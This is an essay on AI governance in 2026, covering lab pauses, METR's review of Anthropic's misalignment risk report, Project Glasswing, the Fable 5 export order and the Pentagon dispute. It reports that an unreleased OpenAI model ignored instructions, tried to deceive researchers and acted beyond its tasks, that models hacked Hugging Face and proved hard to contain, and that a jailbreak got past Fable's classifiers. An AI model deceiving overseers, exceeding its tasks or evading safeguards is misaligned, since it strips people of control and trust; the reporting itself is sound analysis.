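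In this example, any penalty above 1 is enough if the labs are certain to pay it. If the government catches only one violation in four, the penalty has to be above 4. Existing state laws fall far short of this. SB 53 does not require a pause, and its fines are trivial for a company of Anthropic's size.

The law also has to cover both labs. If it penalises only A, then A pauses and scores 0 while B continues and scores 4. The same problem underlies the worry about China, and it is a reason to prefer a federal law to a state law, and an international agreement to either.

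The table makes voluntary restraint look more hopeless than it is. Safety can attract customers and staff, which is the basis of Amodei's "race to the top". Suppose a reputation for caution were worth an extra 1.5 points to a lab that paused. Pausing would then score 4.5, against 4 for continuing, if its rival paused, and 1.5, against 1, if its rival continued, so the lab would pause even without a law. Anthropic argues both that caution is good for business and that too much of it would hurt a lab. These claims are compatible if they refer to different safety measures. A filter that blocks questions about weapons may well pay for itself by reassuring customers, but a year-long pause probably would not.

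Real labs also face the same choice many times. A lab that breaks a joint pause gains 1 point once, but if its rival responds by continuing as well, it loses 2 points in every later round. This can keep both labs to the pause if each can see what the other is doing. They can easily see whether a rival has released a model, but not whether it is training one. Anthropic's new promise to match the safety measures of careful rivals is an attempt at this kind of cooperation, and it depends on "strong evidence" of what those rivals are doing.

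A lab that sees little danger in its models may score the outcomes quite differently. It might prefer to continue even if every other lab did too, in which case only enforcement would make it stop, since neither a good example nor a mutual agreement would persuade it.

Finally, the table includes only two choices, but a lab can also hold back one model for a month while it keeps working on others. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow development without help from regulators. OpenAI's conduct in the second half of 2026 suggests that a company can do so, at least briefly.

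### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, the company paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its isolation, monitoring and alignment training. OpenAI says the pause covered "certain" training, while Deepa Seetharaman reported that it stopped much of the company's model development. OpenAI held back some larger runs for longer and restarted a major one on 28 August under stricter requirements.

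In early August OpenAI also concluded that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in its next model, Astra. It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet tighter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI now puts such models through an alignment evaluation that can block them even from internal use. That goes further than most of the laws, which have few rules on what a lab may do with a model before release.

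OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), summarising a *Wall Street Journal* report, the model ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks.

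No law made OpenAI give up this product, and its rivals had not agreed to wait. The decision is the best evidence from 2026 that self-regulation can work. But OpenAI gave up fairly little, since it still had one of the strongest models on the market and released another, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. The decision shows that a leading lab will accept a delay of several weeks, but it is much weaker evidence of what the lab would do if the problem took a year to fix and a competitor was about to overtake it.

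OpenAI also wrote the standard, ran the tests and decided how to respond to the result. On 29 September, the day after OpenAI confirmed the decision, the *New York Times* reported that the company's executives had set aside internal warnings. Both accounts can be true, because a company may act on one warning and dismiss another. Companies have an incentive to publicise the warnings they act on, but outsiders learn about the dismissed ones only if someone discloses them. OpenAI said in November that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

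### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic has let outsiders examine some of its judgements. The most important reviewer is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of the claims about automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. In October it reviewed a harder part of the next report, on whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend.

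As of July 2026, Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in February. *Risk Report* (2026) argues that Anthropic's models are probably not hiding strong abilities, that the misbehaviour the company knows about is unlikely to do great harm, and that severe, pervasive misalignment it has not discovered is very unlikely. The report also argues that monitoring and other controls would probably limit the damage if some of these claims were wrong. Anthropic had Claude review the assessment too, but this provides limited reassurance because the assessment concerns whether Claude can be trusted.

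METR published its conclusions on 20 October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

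This kind of reassurance weakens with every more capable model. A lab whose safeguards were known to work could keep its risk low as its models improved, but METR did not find that Anthropic had such safeguards.

The review also shows the value of giving outside reviewers access to unpublished evidence. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, METR concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

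METR, then called ARC Evals, advised Anthropic on its first Responsible Scaling Policy. That connection does not seem to have softened METR's review, and Anthropic deserves some credit for opening itself to criticism when no American law required it to. But METR could only publish its opinion and could not make Anthropic improve its monitoring or delay a model. The later proposals for embedded evaluators would give outsiders more access than METR had.

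### The threshold Anthropic says it has crossed

Three weeks after the review, Anthropic announced that it had reached one of the most serious thresholds in its policy, which concerns AI that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the announcement in a 10 November amendment to the company's prospectus. Anthropic said it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen current models do. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this.

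Under the old policy, if Anthropic had reached such a threshold, it would have had to have much stronger safeguards ready, invoke its exception for cases where rivals were careless, or pause. Under the new policy, it has to pursue its security and monitoring projects and report on the risks, but it does not have to pause. The company withdrew its promise to pause less than nine months before that promise could have taken effect.

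Treating the threshold as crossed early, on the basis of a forecast, is the cautious choice. Anthropic might have been slower to announce it if the announcement had meant stopping work, which supports the argument that the old policy discouraged candour. But a lab can now say publicly that it has reached a dangerous stage and continue working, as critics of the revision feared.

The policy requires an outside review when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed this threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic's announcement was about its general progress, not a particular model, so it is unclear whether the requirement applies yet.

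### Who could overrule Anthropic's executives

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. The main check on them is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own shares in the company. The Trust elects a majority of the board, according to *Fortune*'s account of the company's October 2026 filing to go public.

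The Trust also has some powers under the policy itself. If Anthropic justifies a dangerous model partly by pointing to its competitors, both the Trust and the board must approve the Risk Report. By July 2026 the Trust could also demand an outside review and had to approve the choice of reviewer, whereas in February the company only had to consult it. However, the July version reduced staff access to unredacted reports. In February Anthropic promised to show them to all staff with ordinary clearance, but the July version guarantees this to only 200 employees and gives the rest a lightly redacted copy.

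The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Trust, which has no veto, so the trustees could not have directly blocked the removal of the pause commitment. They could elect different directors, but that is a slow way to influence a decision about an imminent model release.

The founders control most other votes. *Fortune* reported that the seven of them jointly own a company whose single share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the directors whom the Trust elects. This control ends if the number of founders in that company stays below three for 90 days. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing the vote.

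This arrangement makes it easier for Anthropic to hold a model back, because it protects the company from shareholders who might want faster releases and could otherwise dismiss the board after a bad quarter. But it also makes the safety of the company's decisions depend on a small group of people, most of all Amodei, who is both a founder and the chief executive. The Trust's powers have no end date but can be amended.

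Employees are another possible check. The policy lets them report violations anonymously and forbids agreements that would stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer also go to a board member. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models were safe to release. It also reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests.

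Some of the employees thought the problems were fixable, and others wanted training to stop. They were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases. The report does not make clear how many employees hold these views, but they have seen evidence the public has not, and they have a financial reason to play the dangers down.

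### The charge that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company"

A week before the Axios report, a coalition of critics had published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its organisers cite Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitment to pause. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, counted more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark chairs, has also criticised the company's race towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

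They are right about that decision, and the announcement of 10 November supports their complaint that Anthropic is moving quickly towards the self-improving AI it warns about. But calling the company unsafe doesn't show that it is less safe than its rivals, and the collective action argument is about what those rivals would do if Anthropic stopped. Anthropic has answered this kind of criticism in much the same way for years. Amodei repeated on 30 November that in a world where many actors can build powerful AI, the size of the risk depends heavily on how they build it.

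A better reply would be to show that the company is willing to stop. On the same day, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Nine months earlier, it had argued that it could not promise to pause alone. But the announcement covers general release, and many of the dangers that worry METR and Anthropic's own employees arise while a model is still inside the lab. No law required the pause or determines how long it must last.

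## Claude Mythos Preview: one company holding a dangerous capability

Nearly eight months before that pause, on 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. It instead offered the model to about 50 organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before other companies built models with similar skills. No law required Anthropic to withhold the model or gave anyone else a say in who received it.

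### Who received the model

Anthropic chose the partners, and its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; and Apple, Cisco, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. Anthropic did not name the more than 40 others, which build or maintain critical software. The company promised the participants up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

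The main criterion was how much damage an attack on an organisation's software could do. Anthropic said a major attack on a partner could affect more than 100 million people, according to Digital Today, a Korean technology outlet summarising a TechCrunch report. In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. They had to meet Anthropic's own security criteria, Quartz (2026) reported, and the company declined to name them, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

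Anthropic said at the launch that it had already been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials, but it gave no date for the first briefing. Digital Today lists the US government among the first 50 partners, even though the Defense Department was then in open conflict with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also had early access. No published account suggests that officials chose or had to approve the partners.

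### What the partners fixed

Finding flaws was much faster than fixing them. In a 22 May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one release of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two releases earlier.

Mozilla has staff who can repair its code, but much open-source software depends on volunteers. Some of them asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source projects, which had patched 75 of them.

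The backlog then grew. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 flaws reported to 680 open-source projects by 2 November, and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. Claude models had found 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94% of those to be real. The dashboard understates the programme's benefits because it leaves out what partners fixed in their own products, but outsiders have little other information about those benefits.

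Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software vulnerabilities, checked Anthropic's records about five months after the launch. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, while the detailed ledger behind it showed only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated for severity, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

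The security expert Bruce Schneier had similar doubts about the May figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he called the project "a fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unrepaired flaws secret, since publishing them would help attackers. As a partial substitute, it publishes a hash of each finding, a short code computed from the full description. When Anthropic later releases the description, anyone can recompute the code to confirm that the description hasn't changed. Until then, outsiders can't tell from the hashes how many of the findings are real or serious.

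### How large the jump was

Withholding the model also made it harder to check how dangerous it was. OpenAI's Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing. Yann LeCun dismissed the reaction as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted a sceptic who complained that Anthropic was describing a powerful model that outsiders could not evaluate.

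*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, found that the model improved on earlier ones in a field where abilities were already advancing quickly. The largest gains were in simulated attacks with many steps. But Quinn reported for the technology site DIGIT that the tests could not show whether the model threatened well-defended systems.

The most thorough public review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), separated two skills that an attacker needs and that Anthropic's announcement had praised together. The first is finding a flaw in software, and the second is exploiting it, which means working out how to use a known flaw to crash a program or take it over.

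To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index. Scores had risen along a fairly straight line since early 2025, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because early tests used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview, or benchmarks where the best models already scored close to the maximum.

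The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also paid for much more searching, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, had already used several other AI scanners. Mythos Preview gave them five reports, only one of which identified a real but minor vulnerability.

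Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage over its predecessors in finding flaws probably came from raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. Garrity's figures suggest that the model still judged severity poorly.

The gain in exploitation was real, so Altman's charge is wrong about the model, though it may be partly right about the company's motives. Altman's own company, OpenAI, later adopted a similar practice, saying in September that it would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, gave perhaps the best defence of the programme. He did not think Mythos broke the trend given its larger size, but he thought that it had crossed a threshold at which hacking abilities became "quite scary", and that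 this made Glasswing necessary.

### The case against a single holder

Just Security welcomed Anthropic's decision to withhold the model but warned that the public had to rely on the company's goodwill. The next lab to build such a model might release it quickly, or even publish the weights.

Even a careful company has to decide whom to protect first. Anthropic's initial partners were mostly large technology firms, and energy, water and healthcare had little representation until the June expansion, eight weeks later. There was a case for this order because repairing a widely used operating system also protects the hospitals that run it. A public agency might have made the same choice, but it would probably have had to publish its criteria. A water company it turned down could have appealed or complained to an elected official, while nobody outside Anthropic had a comparable right to challenge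 its list.

A company's security can also fail. Just Security noted that, within weeks of the launch, reports emerged that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos and other Anthropic models. Anthropic's list of software flaws is also worth stealing. By November the company had reported more than 4,400 possible flaws for which it knew of no patch, and it held others that reviewers had confirmed but it had lacked the capacity to report. Someone who stole the list could attack widely used software without the model.

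Finally, a company can misjudge the danger, and the people who would be harmed cannot remove its managers. Most of these people are neither customers nor shareholders of Anthropic, but use a bank or hospital whose software has a flaw.

### The replies

Anthropic's first defence is that releasing the model would have been worse. An attacker can use a flaw as soon as a model finds it, but a defender has to confirm it, write a patch and get users to install it. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch, not counting the time users take to update. Epoch AI agreed that if such abilities were widely available, everyone would probably have to patch much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks.

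This is a convincing reason to withhold the model, which the critics also wanted, but it doesn't justify letting the same company choose the partners, set the security requirements and decide when the danger has passed.

A better answer is that no public body was ready to do the job. The US government could test models that companies volunteered, but it had no licensing system for them. Europe's AI Act was not yet enforceable against model developers, and Just Security points out that the Act leaves companies to decide how far to reduce a risk.

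In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body of companies and public organisations might eventually take over this kind of work. In October, it was still running the programme itself. It moved Glasswing's members into one of three access tiers, which security professionals apply to Anthropic to join, making an emergency measure part of how it sells its models.

There is also a case against state control. Intelligence agencies use security flaws to break into foreign networks, and a flaw is useful to them only until someone repairs it, so officials who control a model that finds flaws may be tempted to keep some secret. They may also use their power over a lab to punish it for an unrelated dispute, or act on poor evidence. Events in June gave critics of government control an example.

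### The June release and the government's order

On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a public release of a model like Mythos Preview. On 9 June it released two versions of one such model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of Glasswing partners.

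Fable's main protection was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that appear to seek help with hacking. Anthropic deliberately made them overcautious, so only requests that looked clearly harmless got through. In the month before the launch, it had doubled the staff working on these safeguards. Testers, including teams from the US and British governments, had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat them and had found no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. This gave Anthropic some basis for changing its mind, but Anthropic itself had set the standard in May and decided in June that it had met it.

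Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it shut off access for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon without specific details of the security concern.

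The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. They had found a way to make Fable identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models could find the same flaws and every model the company tried could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it also reported that the Commerce Department's testing centre had examined the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

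The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called it an unprecedented use of export control law, because officials had treated the mere use of a model as covered by rules about transferring sensitive technology.

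On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. For a few days the government chose which organisations could use a dangerous model, as Anthropic had done in April, and it shared even less about its reasons. The government lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupted ordinary programming work more often.

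The episode complicates both sides of the argument. In April, Just Security wrote that no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing Mythos, but in June a government forced Fable, a closely related model, off the market within hours. It improvised with an old law, which is a poor substitute for a regulator with published standards. Anthropic's cooperation also had limits. Before the order, Amodei reportedly refused requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, citing Politico). If Fable had been dangerous, the government would have needed the power to compel him.

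Anthropic drew the same distinction. It complied with the order and said that government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". It also promised officials earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks, which would rate how much extra ability a technique gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to discover and use. Such a scale might have prevented the dispute over Amazon's report. These commitments were voluntary, but the testing law Anthropic was proposing at the time would have made some of them compulsory.

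### The cryptography disclosure

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Both found them in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. Nobody could patch these flaws one program at a time.

The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing them means replacing the affected methods. The companies urged everyone to move faster to the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers and do not share these weaknesses. They saw no immediate threat to the public, but both are moving their own systems by the first half of 2027, having previously planned to take several years.

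Anthropic had been more open about earlier discoveries. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how Mythos Preview had found better attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a reduced version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. In December, the companies withheld the names of the vulnerable algorithms, their own methods, and the exact dates of discovery. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when".

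| Decision in 2026 | Who made it | What others contributed | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| April: withhold Mythos Preview | Anthropic | US officials discussed the model with the company; the British institute tested it | Some partners' names and the number of flaws found |
| 9 June: release Fable 5 | Anthropic | US and British officials helped test the safeguards | Anyone could try the model |
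| 12 June: suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The US government, for foreigners; Anthropic extended it to everyone | Amazon's researchers supplied the report behind it | Anthropic's account; the order stayed secret |
| December: disclose the weaknesses but not the methods | Anthropic and OpenAI, in consultation with the US government | Officials advised on content and timing | That the weaknesses exist, but not where |

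The December arrangement was better than April's in one respect, because the companies and the government planned the disclosure together. But consultation isn't a rule, and the statement leaves open who would have prevailed if they had disagreed about whether to publish.

The coordination also came late. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting signals before the statement. On 30 November Anthropic announced a theoretical attack, unrelated to the secret weaknesses, on standards built for the quantum era. Two days later the National Security Agency called for encryption upgrades to be accelerated immediately, while a separate government statement the same day denied any "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrencies fell sharply, and even security experts struggled to tell how serious the danger was.

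Secrecy may not last long, since two labs had already found weaknesses independently. The companies warned that "American labs are not the only research labs" and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a good reason to look for weaknesses and warn people early, and it makes it important who receives the full warning. Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government know which algorithms are weak and can replace the most exposed systems first. A bank that has read only the public statement has to upgrade without knowing which of its systems are most at risk.

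## The Pentagon dispute: who sets the limits on use

While Anthropic was deciding who could use Mythos Preview, it was suing the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department had demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack people without human control. The government responded by trying to cut the company off from every federal agency and military contractor. One federal court has since struck down most of these measures, while another has upheld one.

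### What Anthropic refused

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on one of Anthropic's two lawsuits in August 2026. According to her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had loosened its usual rules for military customers, letting them use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited the two uses that later caused the dispute.

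In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two of its restrictions.

Amodei thought Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that lawmakers had not considered when they wrote existing law. If the law lets an agency read anyone's public posts, a team of analysts might follow a few hundred people, but an AI model could follow millions, and each step would still be lawful. A promise to obey the law would therefore not have met Anthropic's objection.

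The restrictions were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do, and it could not change or shut down a model once the department had installed it.

### The ultimatum

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. Hegseth said that if Amodei refused, the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. The department might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

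Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

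The department produced its justification after Hegseth's announcement. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page risk assessment dated 2 March, one business day after the announcement. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to a deal.

More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the full measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

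### What OpenAI and other labs accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In January Hegseth had ordered officials to include "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services, so OpenAI presumably accepted some version of it.

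OpenAI's deal also seems to have included a technical safeguard. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei mentioned a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on, and dismissed it as "safety theater". Amodei was an angry rival, so his description is poor evidence of how well the safeguard works. A model that refuses certain requests can stop a soldier from breaking the rules, but this is different from the contractual limits Anthropic wanted, which would have ruled out some things the law allows.

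Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google, who wrote in a personal capacity. TechNet, the trade group that had opposed Illinois's audits, also filed a brief supporting the company. Companies that disagree with Anthropic about regulation still have reason to fear a government that punishes a supplier for turning down a contract.

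### Should a supplier decide?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and said such decisions did not belong to "unelected tech executives". This is a serious argument because voters can remove a president, Congress can change the law, and courts can stop officials who break it, but the public has no comparable control over Amodei.

The department also had practical worries. Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic had told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its restrictions, an arrangement no commander would want to depend on. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the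 government, similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a military cannot plan with confidence if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

But the department could avoid that uncertainty by buying from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. "Veto power" is also an exaggeration, because Anthropic could decline to sell Claude for a purpose but could not stop the military from using another company's model for it. Even Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

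OpenAI was ready to sell to the Pentagon in February 2026, which weakens Hegseth's argument. His argument would be much stronger if only a few labs could supply the technology and all of them refused the same uses, because private companies would then be setting military policy for the whole country.

If another lab will supply the Pentagon, Anthropic's refusal keeps Claude out of mass surveillance but doesn't protect Americans from it. Only a law that binds the government, whichever model it uses, could protect them. Anthropic argues similarly about safety when it says that one careful lab cannot restrain the others.

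Anthropic's refusal is in some tension with its view that the industry should not govern AI alone, but the two positions are compatible because a company can want a legal minimum for everyone and still hold itself to a stricter standard. The department, by contrast, was asking for the legal minimum to also be the most a supplier could insist on.

### The two lawsuits

The department relied on a 2010 law covering purchases for national security systems and on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (Mayer Brown, 2026). Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts on 9 March, and the courts reached opposite conclusions.

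Lin suspended the measures in the California case on 26 March and ruled against the government on most claims on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael had written in his assessment that the company's risk level rose partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before punishing it.

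The 2010 law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and Lin saw no basis for suspecting Anthropic of sabotage. Michael had first told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. When the company showed that it could not, the government argued instead that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version. Yet by April, according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency had begun to deploy Mythos. Her ruling left the department free to choose another supplier.

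Government lawyers also retreated from Hegseth's announcement, conceding that he had no legal basis for ordering contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they said contractors could still use Claude for work outside the department. The designation would not even stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system.

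The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, was more sympathetic to the government. On 8 April it refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtains AI during a war. On 25 September it ruled 2–1 for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the department's view that using Claude posed a risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

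Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". That is a fair description of Claude, but also of every other lab's models. In the California case, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in this respect than its competitors'. That left the department's distrust of the company, which is much harder for a court to test.

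| Measure | What it did | Result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 27 February | Told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | Lin found it retaliatory and ruled against agencies that carried it out |
| Hegseth's announcement, 27 February | Told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic | Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Designation under the 2010 law, 3 March | Excluded Anthropic from contracts for national security systems | Lin ruled it unlawful |
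| Exclusion under the 2018 law, 3 March | Kept Claude out of the department's supply chain | D.C. Circuit upheld it; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

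### What the case means for a power to block models

Opponents of strict regulation can fairly cite this case, in which an administration that wanted something from a lab used its power to hurt the lab's business. If the administration could also block models, it might delay a release until the company changed a contract or stopped criticising the president. In his leaked memo, Amodei claimed that the department disfavoured Anthropic partly because the company supported AI regulation. Lin's finding of retaliation did not depend on that claim, but a government willing to punish one kind of criticism might well punish other kinds too.

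However, officials did all this without a law that let them block AI models. They used two procurement laws and threatened to use the 1950 Defense Production Act. In June the government used export controls to take Claude Fable 5 off the market. Whether or not Congress created a new power to block models, officials would keep these older powers unless Congress restricted their use against AI companies.

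The 2010 law already had the published criteria, defined procedure and court review that a blocking power is usually said to need. Before making a designation, the defense secretary must consult officials, determine in writing that milder measures would not work, and explain to Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth told Congress that no milder measures were available but did not discuss any. Under the department's regulations, the risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, not from Michael.

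These rules didn't prevent the designation, but they gave Lin specific grounds for overturning it, and she suspended it within a month. The June export order was secret, so outsiders had much less information with which to judge it.

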